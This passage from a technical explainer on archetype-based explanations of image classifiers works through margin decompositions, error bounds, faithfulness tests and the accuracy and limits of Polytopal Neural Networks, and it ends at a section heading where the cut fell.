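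If the archetypes come from image patches, the exemplars can be patches too, which removes much of the irrelevant background. Wedenborg and colleagues did this with 200 archetypes for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They showed the full training images and outlined the patches with the largest weights. Their explanation of a snake photograph involved two archetypes. The exemplars of one showed a small snake in a larger scene, and those of the other showed the scale pattern of a hognose snake. Most patches of the photograph were close to the scene archetype, but those on the head were mainly described by the scale archetype.

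A patch's latent representation also contains information from its surroundings, because earlier layers combine neighbouring regions and attention can combine distant ones. A tight crop of scales might therefore leave out the part of the scene that influenced the patch's vector. Outlining the patch in the full image keeps this context visible but brings back some of the ambiguity. If the analyst pooled each image into one vector before extracting the archetypes, a crop would be misleading, because the match is with the whole image.

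### Medical and personal images

Exemplars from medical or personal collections expose real people. The risk is greater than with randomly chosen examples, because archetypes lie at the edge of the data, and someone with an unusual condition or appearance is easier to recognize. The same few exemplars also accompany every explanation, so every user sees them.

Each archetypoid is one real individual. Vinué and colleagues developed archetypoids partly to find real people, such as employees a manufacturer should ask to test a new production line. This is useful when those people have agreed to take part, but a hospital that publishes an archetypoid publishes one patient's image. Publishing a blended archetype can have nearly the same effect if one patient contributes 95% of it.

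The safest option is to extract the archetypes from the private collection and take the nearest images from a separate set that the hospital has permission to show. The matches may be worse, and the reported distances will show by how much. Using decoded pictures also avoids showing a stored photograph directly. However, a generative model can reproduce its training images, so the analyst should compare each decoded picture with the most similar ones before releasing it.

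## Tracing the mixture to the predicted class

An image's weights and residual describe where it lies in a layer's latent space, but they do not by themselves determine its label. Two classifiers that share every layer except the last give a photograph the same latent representation, and therefore the same weights and exemplars, yet one may label it "heron" and the other "gull". In their January 2026 study, Wedenborg and colleagues present mixtures of archetypes as explanations of individual decisions. To explain a decision this way, an analyst also has to work out how each archetype affects the class scores.

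### The margin of a mixture

The class margin is the score of one class minus the score of a competing class. If the final layer is linear, the margin of a latent representation h has the same form as the scores:

m(h) = v · h + b

Here v is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and b is the difference between their constants. A positive margin means the first class has the higher score.

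The latent representation equals its closest mixture plus the residual, h = Σₖ sₖ aₖ + r. Substituting this into the margin gives

m(h) = Σₖ sₖ (v · aₖ) + b + v · r

Because the weights sum to one, b is the same as Σₖ sₖ b, so each archetype can take its share of the constant:

m(h) = Σₖ sₖ m(aₖ) + v · r

The image's margin is therefore the weighted average of the archetypes' margins, plus a term from the residual. Crabbé and colleagues use the same property in SimplEx, which requires a linear final layer. The archetypes' margins are the same for every image, so the analyst can compute them once and print them beside the exemplars.

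The table continues the earlier example, with stork, gull and reed-bed archetypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). It shows the calculation for the images at (1, 2) and (3, 3), assuming that the margin of "gull" over "heron" is 2x − y − 2.5.

| Part of the explanation | Own margin | Contribution for (1, 2) | Contribution for (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storks | −2.5 | 0.25 × −2.5 = −0.625 | 0 |
| Gulls | 5.5 | 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.375 | 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 |
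| Reed beds | −6.5 | 0.5 × −6.5 = −3.25 | 0.5 × −6.5 = −3.25 |
| Mixture | | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual | | 0 | 1 |
| True margin | | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The image at (1, 2) has no residual, so the mixture gives the true margin of −2.5, and the classifier prefers "heron". The reed-bed exemplars contain no birds, but their archetype favours "heron" more strongly than the stork archetype does. This gives us reason to suspect that the classifier relies on reeds, and the weights alone could not have shown it.

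The calculation works for scores but not for probabilities. If these were the only two classes, a margin of −2.5 would mean an 8% probability of "gull", but averaging the archetypes' probabilities with the same weights would give 27%. With more than two classes, the analyst repeats the calculation for each relevant competing class, because an archetype can favour "heron" over "gull" and still favour "pelican" over "heron".

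### When the residual reverses the class

For the image at (3, 3), the mixture has a margin of −0.5, which corresponds to "heron", but the classifier chooses "gull", with a margin of 0.5. The residual is (1, 1) and v is (2, −1), so the residual adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the margin and reverses its sign. A reader who added up only the archetypes' contributions would therefore explain "heron", not "gull".

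A longer residual does not always change the margin more. An image at (1, 6) is closest to the reed-bed archetype, and its residual, (1, 2), has a length of about 2.2, compared with 1.4 for the image at (3, 3). But this residual is at right angles to v, so it contributes 2 − 2 = 0, and the image has the same margin as the archetype, −6.5. The explanation should therefore report the residual's contribution to the margin as well as its length. If that contribution has the opposite sign to the mixture's margin and is larger in magnitude, the archetypes do not explain the label.

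The way the archetypes are fitted makes such reversals a predictable risk. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *FACE* that non-negative matrix factorization favours the directions in which the latent representations vary most, which need not be the ones that separate the classes. Archetypal analysis has the same weakness because it also minimizes squared distance without regard to the class scores.

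### A bound on the error

A reader who knows only the residual's length can still limit the possible error. In the supplement to their SimplEx paper, Crabbé and colleagues prove that

‖l(ĥ) − l(h)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ₒₚ · ‖r‖

Here ĥ is the closest mixture, l is the linear final layer and ‖l‖ₒₚ is its operator norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector. The proof takes one line. Because the layer is linear, the error in the scores is what the layer makes of the difference ĥ − h, and the layer cannot stretch that difference by more than the operator norm. The same argument for a single margin gives

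|m(ĥ) − m(h)| ≤ ‖v‖ · ‖r‖

If the absolute value of the mixture's margin exceeds the right-hand side, the residual cannot have reversed the order of the two classes. For example, an image at (5, −1) is closest to the gull archetype, which has a margin of 5.5. The residual's length is 1.41 and the length of v is 2.24, so the error is at most their product, 3.16. The true margin must therefore be at least 2.3, so the classifier must score "gull" above "heron".

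The image at (3, 3) has a residual of the same length, so the same limit of 3.16 applies. But its mixture has a margin of only −0.5, so the image's margin could be anywhere from about −3.7 to 2.7. The bound is too loose to settle the class because this range includes both positive and negative values.

The bound is usually even looser in a real layer, because it covers the worst case, in which the residual points exactly along v. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with v, so the actual error would be roughly a twentieth of the bound. But residuals are not random, so the analyst cannot just divide the bound by 20. With access to the network, it is better to compute v · r exactly and keep the bound for general guarantees, such as a limit on the error for all images whose residuals are shorter than some length.

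The bound also depends on the scale of the scores. Bhusal and colleagues argue that even a tiny reconstruction error does not limit how much the predicted probabilities can change, because large weights in the final layer can magnify the error. They are right about probabilities, but multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the mixture's margin and the residual's contribution by ten, so rescaling alone cannot change which class scores highest.

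### When non-linear layers follow

If the archetypes come from an earlier layer, the margin of a mixture is generally not the average of the archetypes' margins. Suppose the later layers turn a point (x, y) into a margin of 3 − |x − y| for "gull" over "heron". The gull archetype at (4, 0) and the reed-bed archetype at (0, 4) both have a margin of −1, which favours "heron". An image at (2, 2), halfway between them, has a margin of 3, which favours "gull". The mixture reproduces the image's point with zero residual, but averaging the archetypes' margins would still predict "heron".

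The analyst can run the mixture through the remaining layers to find its actual margin. Dividing that margin among the archetypes is harder and requires a convention. One option is Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from a reference point to the point of interest and adds up the effect of each input along the way. With the archetype weights as inputs, it gives

contribution of archetype k = (sₖ − s⁰ₖ) × (average slope of the margin in sₖ along the line)

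where s⁰ₖ is the weight at the reference point. The contributions sum to the difference in margin between the two ends of the line. Moving from the gull archetype to (2, 2) lowers the weight on gulls by 0.5 and raises the weight on reed beds by 0.5. Each change contributes 2, which accounts for the rise from −1 to 3. If the reference point is the stork archetype at (0, 0), the margin is 3 at both ends, and the contributions sum to zero. The result is meaningful only together with the reference point.

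Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, provide some evidence for this choice. They measured how concepts in one layer of a vision network influence concepts in a later layer, and compared several ways of computing that influence using tests that insert and delete concepts. Integrated Gradients was the most faithful. However, their concepts were not archetypes, and deletion tests have problems too.

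### Which test to run

One correct explanation is little evidence that the method is reliable, so a user should test it on many images. Researchers have no single accepted test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper studies explanations that score or select input features, but two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, have close counterparts for archetypes. Sufficiency measures whether the prediction holds when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens when those features are deleted.

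The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can easily give different results. Suppose an image has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two nearly identical stork archetypes. Keeping either one preserves the label "heron", so each is sufficient. Removing either one also preserves the label, so neither passes the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test depends on what people infer about the model from the explanation. A user of a post hoc archetype explanation might hold any of three beliefs, each of which needs its own test: that the mixture contains enough information to determine the label, that a particular archetype matters to the label, or that the archetypes would expose a classifier's reliance on a false cue.

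### Replacing representations with their mixtures

To find out whether the mixtures retain what determines the label, the analyst can substitute them for the original representations:

1. Take several thousand images that played no part in extracting the archetypes.
2. Compute each image's closest mixture and pass it through the remaining layers in place of the original representation.
3. Compare the predicted class, the margins and all the class probabilities with the original ones.

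The set should include images the classifier gets wrong, because those are often the ones that need explaining. The analyst should also report results by predicted class and by margin size. A small residual contribution can reverse a narrow decision, so a high overall score may come mostly from easy images.

Bhusal and colleagues ran this kind of test on ResNet-34, a convolutional network. They started with images that the network classified correctly, so any error had to come from the replacement. With reconstructions from CRAFT, a concept method based on non-negative matrix factorization, accuracy fell to 40% for the class "train". Their own method, FACE, kept it at 100% for every class. FACE's factorization penalizes changes to the classifier's probabilities, so the result shows that the penalty works but doesn't show that FACE recovered the classifier's reasoning. An analyst could add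 a similar penalty to archetypal analysis, but the archetypes would no longer be simply the best summary of the layer's geometry.

Comparing only the top class can hide large errors. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), Kumar and Ahuja tested how well a simple weighted sum of concepts reproduces the scores of a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into 101 classes. ICE, another method based on matrix factorization, gave the same top class as the classifier for 98.9% of the images, but its class probabilities differed from the classifier's by an average of 0.628, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A sparse autoencoder matched the top class almost equally often, for 99.2% of the images, but its probabilities differed by only 0.195.

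Part of ICE's error may come from the test, because ICE computes the importance of its concepts separately, and multiplying importance by concept strength is not guaranteed to give a class score. Archetype explanations avoid this problem when the final layer is linear, because the reader's weighted sum of archetype scores then equals the score the network would compute from the mixture.

Kumar and Ahuja also propose checking that an explanation's score gets worse as the explanation is made more random. They built a perfect explanation from the final layer's weights and replaced the importance of each concept with a random number. The top class still agreed for 97.5% of the images, but the difference in probabilities rose from 0 to 0.862. For archetypes, the analyst can repeat the replacement test with K randomly chosen images as the corners. If these preserve the predictions as well as the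 archetypes do, the test gives no reason to prefer the archetypes.

If the predictions stay the same when the representations are replaced with their mixtures, the mixtures contain enough information to determine them. This does not show that a reader can get that information from the exemplars. If a prediction changes and the final layer is linear, the cause is the residual. With non-linear layers, another possible cause is that the mixture lies in an empty part of the polytope, where the network behaves unpredictably because no real image has produced an input there.

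A variation is to swap the mixtures of two images and leave their residuals in place. In a similar experiment on deepfake detectors, *Why Fake?* (2026) combined the concept coefficients of one example with the residual of another. The prediction matched that of the example that supplied the coefficients in 87.34% of cases, which suggests that the coefficients largely determine the prediction. However, if a detector only chooses between "real" and "fake", many pairs would agree by chance, so this figure should be compared with the result for randomly chosen coefficients.

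### Removing an archetype

To test whether an archetype matters, the analyst sets its weight to zero, rescales the other weights to sum to one and recomputes the prediction. Wedenborg and colleagues remove the archetype with the largest weight in their Polytopal Neural Network and compare the effect with that of removing a random one. The table shows all three removals for the image at (1, 2), whose original margin is −2.5.

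| Archetype removed | New weights | New position | New margin | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storks | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | (1.33, 2.67) | −2.5 | 0.75 |
| Gulls | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | (0, 2.67) | −5.17 | 1.20 |
| Reed beds | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (2, 0) | 1.5 | 2.24 |

Only removing the reed beds changes the label to "gull". Removing the storks has no effect on the margin, although they contributed −0.625 to it. For a linear final layer, the change from removing archetype k is

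sₖ / (1 − sₖ) × (m(ĥ) − m(aₖ))

The stork archetype has the same margin as the mixture, so removing it leaves the margin unchanged. An archetype's contribution therefore differs from the effect of removing it, and the explanation should make clear which one is shown. The formula is undefined when the archetype's weight is 1, because there are no other weights to rescale.

Random removal is a weak comparison. If only three of ten archetypes have positive weights, 70% of random removals change nothing. The factor sₖ / (1 − sₖ) also grows quickly with the weight, from 0.11 for a weight of 0.1 to 9 for a weight of 0.9, so removing the top archetype usually moves the mixture much further than removing another one, and could change more predictions for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would choose only among archetypes with positive weights, and would move the mixture by the same distance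 in random directions within the polytope.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, partly because there is no obvious way to delete a concept. In the example above, the result depends on the method of deletion. Rescaling the weights after removing the reed beds puts the image at (2, 0), where the classifier predicts "gull". If the analyst instead finds the closest mixture of the two remaining archetypes, the image moves to (1, 0), with a margin of −0.5, and the classifier still predicts "heron". The analyst should run both versions and be cautious about conclusions that hold in only one.

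They also object that deletion can create unnatural representations, and a non-linear network may respond to these in ways unrelated to the deleted concept. Rescaling keeps the mixture inside the polytope, but possibly in a region that contains no data. The analyst can check this by comparing the mixture's distance to the nearest real images before and after the removal. A linear final layer does not behave erratically in empty regions, but the result may still be for a point that no photograph could produce.

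If removing an archetype changes more predictions than a fair comparison does, the classifier's output depends on that part of the mixture. The test does not show which visible feature of the exemplars is responsible. If removing the archetype has no effect, it may be irrelevant, or a near-duplicate may have taken its place, as with the two stork archetypes.

### Planting a false cue

One common purpose of an explanation is to find out whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore. Shanklin and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of such an error and misdirect the attempt to correct it. The analyst can test for this by building a classifier with a known fault:

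1. Paste a small white square into 90% of the training images of gulls and 5% of the others, and train a classifier on them.
2. Paste the square into new photographs of herons and count how many the classifier now labels "gull". This confirms that it uses the square.
3. Extract archetypes from a collection that contains both marked and unmarked images.
4. Look for an archetype whose exemplars contain the square, whose margin favours "gull" and whose weight rises when the square appears.

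The margin formula shows how much of the square's effect the archetypes capture. If s′ₖ and r′ are an image's weights and residual after the analyst adds the square, the change in margin is

Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) m(aₖ) + v · (r′ − r)

Suppose the square moves a photograph of a heron from (1, 2) to (3, 3). The photograph's margin rises by 3, from −2.5 to 0.5. The mixture's margin rises by 2, from −2.5 to −0.5, so the archetypes account for two-thirds of the change and the residual for the rest. The weight on storks falls from 0.25 to 0, and the weight on gulls rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Unless the gull exemplars contain the square, the reader sees only that the photograph has become more like a gull, not that the square caused the change.

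The test also needs a control, so the analyst trains a second classifier on images in which the square is equally common in every class and does not help predict the label. This network may still encode the square, and an archetype of marked images may appear. Such an archetype would show that the network detects the square, but not that the square affects the predicted class. To test for that effect, the analyst checks whether adding the square changes the margin.

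If the archetypes reveal the square, the method can detect a cue of that kind and strength in that layer. A white square is an easy case because it looks the same in every image. Reeds vary and appear with water and mist, so they may be blended with other features in an archetype, or left in the residual if they account for little of the variation. Repeating the test with weaker cues, such as a square in 60% of the gull images or a changed background, shows roughly how strong a false cue must be for the archetypes to reveal it.

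## Building the mixture into the classifier

If the final layer is linear, a post hoc archetype explanation can point to the wrong class only because of the residual, the part of the latent representation that the classifier uses but the mixture leaves out. The Polytopal Neural Network, published by Wedenborg and colleagues in October 2026, removes the residual from the classifier itself. At each constrained layer, it replaces the latent representation with the closest mixture of archetypes and passes only that mixture to the later layers.

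### From latent representation to mixture

A constrained layer processes an image in four steps:

1. The layers before it compute the latent representation z.
2. The network finds the weights s₁, …, s_K of the mixture closest to z.
3. It computes that mixture, r = Σₖ sₖ aₖ.
4. It passes r to the next layer and discards z.

In the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), images at (3, 3) and (10, 10) both have (2, 2) as their closest mixture. An ordinary classifier with the final layer from the heron example labels both images "gull". With the constraint, the final layer receives (2, 2) for both images and labels both "heron". Training must therefore move the images and the archetypes until any difference that should affect the label appears in the mixture weights.

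The main classifier for small images has two constrained layers. Three convolutional layers reduce the image to 64 numbers, which another layer transforms before the first polytope. One more layer transforms the resulting mixture before the second polytope, and a linear layer computes the class scores. Each image therefore has two sets of weights, and the first set determines the second.

The constraint in a polytopal network can change predictions, unlike the post hoc analysis in the January 2026 study by Wedenborg and colleagues. A polytopal network is therefore a new classifier, so a hospital cannot explain a classifier it already uses by training a polytopal version.

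### The learned corpus

The archetypes have to be mixtures of latent representations, and these change whenever training changes the earlier layers. Recomputing them for the whole training set at every step would take too long. The network instead keeps a small collection of points, called the corpus, and builds the archetypes from that:

A = C Zᶜ

Here Zᶜ contains the latent representations of the corpus, and each row of C gives the proportions for one archetype. A softmax keeps the proportions positive and makes them sum to one.

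The corpus for small images has 2,048 points, each a blend of training images. To create it, Wedenborg and colleagues run archetypal analysis on up to 20,000 training images and pick one anchor image for each point. The anchor starts with a weight of 0.25, and the other 0.75 is spread evenly over the training set. Training then adjusts these weights to improve the classification.

An archetype in this network is a blend of blends, and thousands of images may each contribute a little to it. Listing the largest contributors is therefore less informative than in ordinary archetypal analysis, where a handful of images usually make up the whole archetype. The images nearest to the archetype are better examples here.

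The networks for ImageNet use real patches instead. Each corpus point is the latent representation of one patch of one training photograph, so an analyst can look up the patches that contribute to an archetype. The corpus has 3,200 points for ImageNet-100 and 32,768 for the full set of 1,000 classes. The network recomputes these vectors in every epoch (one pass through the training data). It also replaces corpus points by column generation, an optimization technique that looks for new candidates likely to improve the solution.

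### A small network that estimates the weights

Finding the exact weights takes many pair updates for each image, and training would have to repeat them in every epoch. Wedenborg and colleagues therefore train a small second network, called the amortizer, to estimate the weights in a single pass. For the small-image classifiers, it has two hidden layers, each with 128 or 8K units, whichever is larger.

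They prove that a network of this general kind can compute the weights exactly if the archetypes are linearly independent (no archetype is a weighted sum of the others). The input is the list of dot products between the image and each archetype. The proof has three parts:

1. For any fixed choice of which weights are positive, the best weights are a linear function of the dot products, plus a constant. There are only finitely many such choices, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with one such formula in each. The formulas agree where regions meet.
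2. A finite network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can represent any function of this type exactly.
3. A final step called sparsemax moves any list of numbers to the nearest list of permitted weights. It leaves weights that are already permitted unchanged, so the output stays exact.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that two hidden layers are enough or that training will find the right values. The archetypes also keep moving during training, so Wedenborg and colleagues refit the amortizer every ten epochs in the main experiments. The classification loss never updates the amortizer, which could otherwise learn to output weights that help the classifier but no longer describe where the image lies.

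To check the estimates, they replaced the estimated weights with exact ones in 150 trained autoencoders that have a polytope in the middle. The reconstruction error barely changed in any of them. Close agreement is expected, though, because these autoencoders already refine each estimate with K rounds of pair updates.

The ImageNet networks skip the refinement. During training, Wedenborg and colleagues refit their amortizer when it puts the largest weight on the same archetype as more precise solutions in fewer than 85% of cases. An ImageNet patch's leading archetype may therefore differ from the one an exact calculation would give. The weights still describe exactly what the network passes on, because it computes the mixture from them, but that mixture may not be the closest one.

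### Three training phases

Training the small-image classifier takes three phases:

1. Train an ordinary network without constraints, for up to 200 epochs.
2. Insert the polytopes and train the archetypes and the output layer for up to 60 epochs, while all the other layers of the classifier stay fixed.
3. Train the whole network together for up to 300 epochs, with the convolutional part still fixed for the first 30.

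The second phase tests whether the layers of an ordinary network already suit a mixture, and the third lets those layers adapt. The ImageNet networks follow a shorter schedule that starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. That network stays fixed for the first two epochs, and then the whole model trains for 30 epochs.

The loss in the second and third phases measures only classification errors. It does not penalize long residuals, as ordinary archetypal analysis does. Training on these errors corrects one weakness of the post hoc method, which ignores the classes when it places the archetypes. But nothing in the loss directly keeps the archetypes close to the images. An archetype may separate two classes well but have no image nearby, so an explanation still needs to report the distance from each archetype to its exemplars.

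K is also harder to change than in a post hoc analysis. Every new value of K requires repeating the second and third phases, and the resulting classifier may make different predictions. Wedenborg and colleagues recommend the smallest K that gives sufficient accuracy. They use the same K for both polytopes, because trying separate values would mean training many more networks.

### Accuracy

The table compares polytopal networks with unconstrained versions of the same networks. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. PathMNIST, DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST contain images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, respectively.

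| Images | Network | K | Unconstrained | Polytopal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | ConvNeXt, by patch | 25 | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ConvNeXt, by patch | 128 | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen compact transformer | 10 | 94.47% | 94.46% |
| PathMNIST | Small convolutional network | 25 | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| DermaMNIST | Small convolutional network | 25 | 78.6% | 77.4% |
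| BloodMNIST | Small convolutional network | 25 | 98.3% | 98.1% |

Wedenborg and colleagues say the polytopal network keeps 96.9% of the original accuracy on both ImageNet sets. The loss looks worse when measured in errors. On ImageNet-100, the error rate rises from 5.4% to 8.3%, so the polytopal network makes about 50% more mistakes than the original.

Adding archetypes doesn't close this gap. On ImageNet-100, accuracy is 92.0% with 200 archetypes instead of 25, and ranges from 91.9% to 92.5% for the numbers of archetypes in between. On the full ImageNet, doubling the archetypes from 128 to 256 raises accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.9%. The smaller number of dimensions isn't the cause either, because an unconstrained network still reaches 81.1% when it compresses its representation to 128 dimensions, only slightly more than 128 archetypes span. Most of the loss must come from requiring a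 mixture, the unrefined weights or the way the network is trained, but the experiments don't separate these.

The CIFAR-10 result shows almost no loss, but the task is easier for the polytope. The transformer was already trained to separate the ten classes, and only the part after it changed. With ten classes and ten archetypes, each archetype could represent one class. The weights would then be little more than another set of class scores, and a reader would learn nothing about how images vary within a class. An analyst can check whether this happened by looking at which classes have large weights on each archetype.

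The two classifiers may also make different predictions despite their nearly equal accuracy. Each mislabels about 5.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If they made their mistakes on entirely different images, they would disagree on about 11% of the test set.

On the medical sets, accuracy falls by between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy on PathMNIST varies about as much from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the polytopal network. Using only ten archetypes reduces accuracy further, to 88.5% on PathMNIST and 76.4% on DermaMNIST, but makes no difference on BloodMNIST.

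Very small values of K can greatly reduce accuracy. With three archetypes (K = 3), a network with one constrained layer reaches 98.4% accuracy on MNIST, while a network with two reaches 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points over three runs. At K = 10, both reach 99.4%, close to the 99.6% of the unconstrained network.

### The Digits result

The polytopal version fails most clearly on Digits, a collection of 5,620 handwritten numerals with 64 input values each. The ordinary network, a few fully connected layers, is 93.5% accurate. After the second phase, the polytopal version reaches 35.7% with five archetypes and 83.3% with 25. Training everything together improves accuracy but doesn't restore it to the original level.

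The last column of the table shows a variant that also describes each image with K components but allows any weights, including negative ones.

| K | Polytopal, second phase | Polytopal, third phase | Any weights, third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.7% | 45.0% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 54.0% | 64.0% | 93.7% |
| 15 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| 25 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.8% |

These figures contradict the paper's description of the experiment. Wedenborg and colleagues write that accuracy falls very little even with few archetypes, and that the polytopal network consistently beats the variant. On their three other small data sets, the loss of accuracy is indeed small with five or more archetypes. But the polytopal network beats the variant for most values of K only on the breast tumour data. After the third phase, it never beats the variant on the iris flowers, and it beats it on the wines only at K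 = 10.

The variant keeps almost all of the accuracy with only five components, so the problem is not a lack of dimensions. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one may suit this network's layers badly. Training may also get stuck, since accuracy at K = 10 has a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The MNIST results with a convolutional network show that handwriting itself is not the obstacle. Anyone who builds a polytopal classifier should therefore compare its accuracy after the second phase with that of the ordinary network, because a large drop is an early sign that the constraint or its optimization has failed.

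### Training cost

Wedenborg and colleagues timed the training of the small convolutional classifiers on a single graphics card. The table lists the minutes needed for 100 epochs.

| Images | Unconstrained | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.3 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 21.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 2.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 10.5 |

Each training epoch with 25 archetypes takes about five times as long as one without constraints. The three phases also require more epochs than an ordinary network needs.

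Calculating the weights accounts for most of the extra time. A variant that assigns each image entirely to its nearest archetype takes 5.9 minutes on CIFAR-10 with K = 25, compared with 21.1 minutes for the full method. Memory use on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.70 to about 1.2 gigabytes and hardly depends on K.

The learned corpus reduces the time and memory needed for training. Using all 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the corpus would take 4.7 times as long per training step and 9.3 times as much memory as using 2,048 points. The size of the corpus makes no difference after training, because the archetypes are fixed and the network can store them.

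### Class scores as a sum over patches

In the ImageNet networks, every patch has its own weights on a shared set of archetypes. The network averages the patches' mixtures, and a linear layer computes the class scores from the average. If there are T patches and patch t has a weight of sₜₖ on archetype k, the margin of one class over another is

margin = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ sₜₖ m(aₖ)

where m(aₖ) is the archetype's own margin. Nothing is left over, because the network discarded the residuals before averaging. The sum can be grouped by patch, to show which parts of the photograph favour each class, or by archetype, to show which archetypes do.

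Wedenborg and colleagues present both groupings for the snake photograph. Most patches lie near an archetype of small snakes in a larger scene, while the head patches have large weights on an archetype of hognose snake scales. One map shows which class each patch supports most, and others show the weights of selected archetypes across the picture. They report that the head patches had more influence on the prediction.

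A few patches can outweigh the rest. Suppose the photograph has 49 patches, and the margin of "hognose snake" over another snake is −0.5 for the scene archetype and 3 for the scale archetype.

| Patches | Number | Weight on scene | Weight on scales | Margin per patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and background | 40 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −6 |
| Head | 9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 20.7 |

The totals sum to 14.7, and dividing by 49 gives a margin of 0.3, so the network predicts "hognose snake". Forty patches slightly favour the other snake, but nine strongly favour the hognose. A map showing only which class each patch favours would suggest the wrong answer, so the reader also needs the size of each margin.

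Grouping by archetype gives the same result. The photograph has an average weight of 0.77 on the scene archetype, which contributes −0.39, and 0.23 on the scale archetype, which contributes 0.69. Although the scene archetype describes most of the photograph, the scale archetype determines the class because its contribution is larger.

The sum over patches is exact for the patches' latent representations, but not for the pixels in those patches. Earlier layers combine neighbouring regions, so a large margin at the head may depend partly on the sand or leaves around it. An analyst can check this by replacing the background and seeing whether the margins at the head change.

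### Removing the largest archetype

Wedenborg and colleagues also tested whether the output depends on the archetypes with the largest weights. Using the trained small-image classifiers, they removed the archetype with the largest weight for each test image and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. They counted how many predictions changed and compared this with the number that changed when they removed one archetype at random. They repeated the test on networks with between three and 25 archetypes, using five training runs for each.

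Removing the largest archetype changed more predictions than removing a random one. A similar test on autoencoders measured how much the reconstruction of 1,000 test images got worse.

Random removal is a weak comparison, as the previous section explained, and it is harder to interpret when the number of archetypes, K, varies. If the random choice is among all K archetypes, it picks the largest one a third of the time when K is 3, but only 4% of the time when K is 25. The difference between removing the largest archetype and removing a random one could therefore grow with K even if the largest archetype became no more important.

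The test also means something different in a polytopal network than in a post hoc explanation. The later layers receive only the mixture, so the output has to depend on its weights in some way. The test measures how sensitive the output is to a large change in those weights. It does not show that a reader could predict from the exemplars which images would change class. The researchers also did not report the test for the ImageNet networks, which are the source of their most detailed explanations.

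### How far the guarantee reaches

In their conclusion, Wedenborg and colleagues claim "a principled guarantee that the explanations reflect the actual decision-making process". This is partly correct, because the complete list of weights at a constrained layer determines everything the later layers receive. Two images with the same weights must therefore get the same class scores, which a post hoc explanation does not guarantee.

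However, the guarantee applies to the complete list, and a reader may see only a few archetypes out of 200. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) documents a similar problem in networks that classify an image by its similarity to stored example patches, called prototypes. These networks usually display only the prototypes that match best. In an invented example, two penguins match "royal beak" with a score of 8, so they get the same explanation. But the second also matches two emperor penguin features, with scores of 6 and 7, and the network labels it "emperor penguin" instead of "royal penguin".

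Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the best-matching prototypes a display must include to guarantee that every image with the same display gets the same label. The average was about 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for a collection of 200 bird species. MNIST was the only one of the seven data sets for which ten were enough on average.

Archetype weights allow a simpler version of this calculation, because they sum to one. If the displayed archetypes form a set D with a total weight of W, and the final layer is linear, then

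margin ≥ Σ_{k in D} sₖ m(aₖ) + (1 − W) × (lowest margin of any other archetype)

Suppose the analyst sees two archetypes with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and margins of 3 and 1 between two classes. Together they contribute 2 to the image's margin. If the lowest margin among the hidden archetypes is −4, the remaining weight of 0.2 can subtract at most 0.8, so the displayed archetypes are enough to determine which class scores higher. If the lowest margin is −12, the hidden archetypes could subtract up to 2.4 and reverse the order. The analyst can add archetypes to the display until they are enough to determine the result against every competing class.

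The guarantee also doesn't cover what later non-linear layers do with the mixture. Wedenborg and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing their results but not in their conclusion. In the classifier with two polytopes, the weights at the second lead directly to the class scores, but a large weight at the first could favour one class in some images and another in others, depending on the rest of the mixture.

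The layers before the polytope also remain unexplained. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that carefully designed noise or JPEG compression artifacts could cause a prototype network to misidentify which patches were similar. A polytope does not prevent such errors, because the earlier layers compute the latent representation it receives. If compression moved the snake photograph towards a different archetype, the new weights would accurately describe what the later layers received, but the reader would see exemplars that did not resemble the snake.

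The guarantee also doesn't cover the meaning people find in the exemplars. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on networks that use prototypes for parts of an image. They point out that showing several patches for each prototype makes the common pattern clearer, but the viewer still has to infer what it is. They also warn that a rectangular patch usually contains more than one visual feature, which invites confirmation bias because people may notice the feature they already expected the network to use.

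The same can happen with the snake. Someone who knows that hognose snakes have distinctive scales will readily accept scales as the reason for the prediction, although the network may have responded to colour or head shape. Wedenborg and colleagues report no user study, so it is unknown whether readers of these explanations would identify the right feature.

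## Comparing archetypes with other example-based explanations

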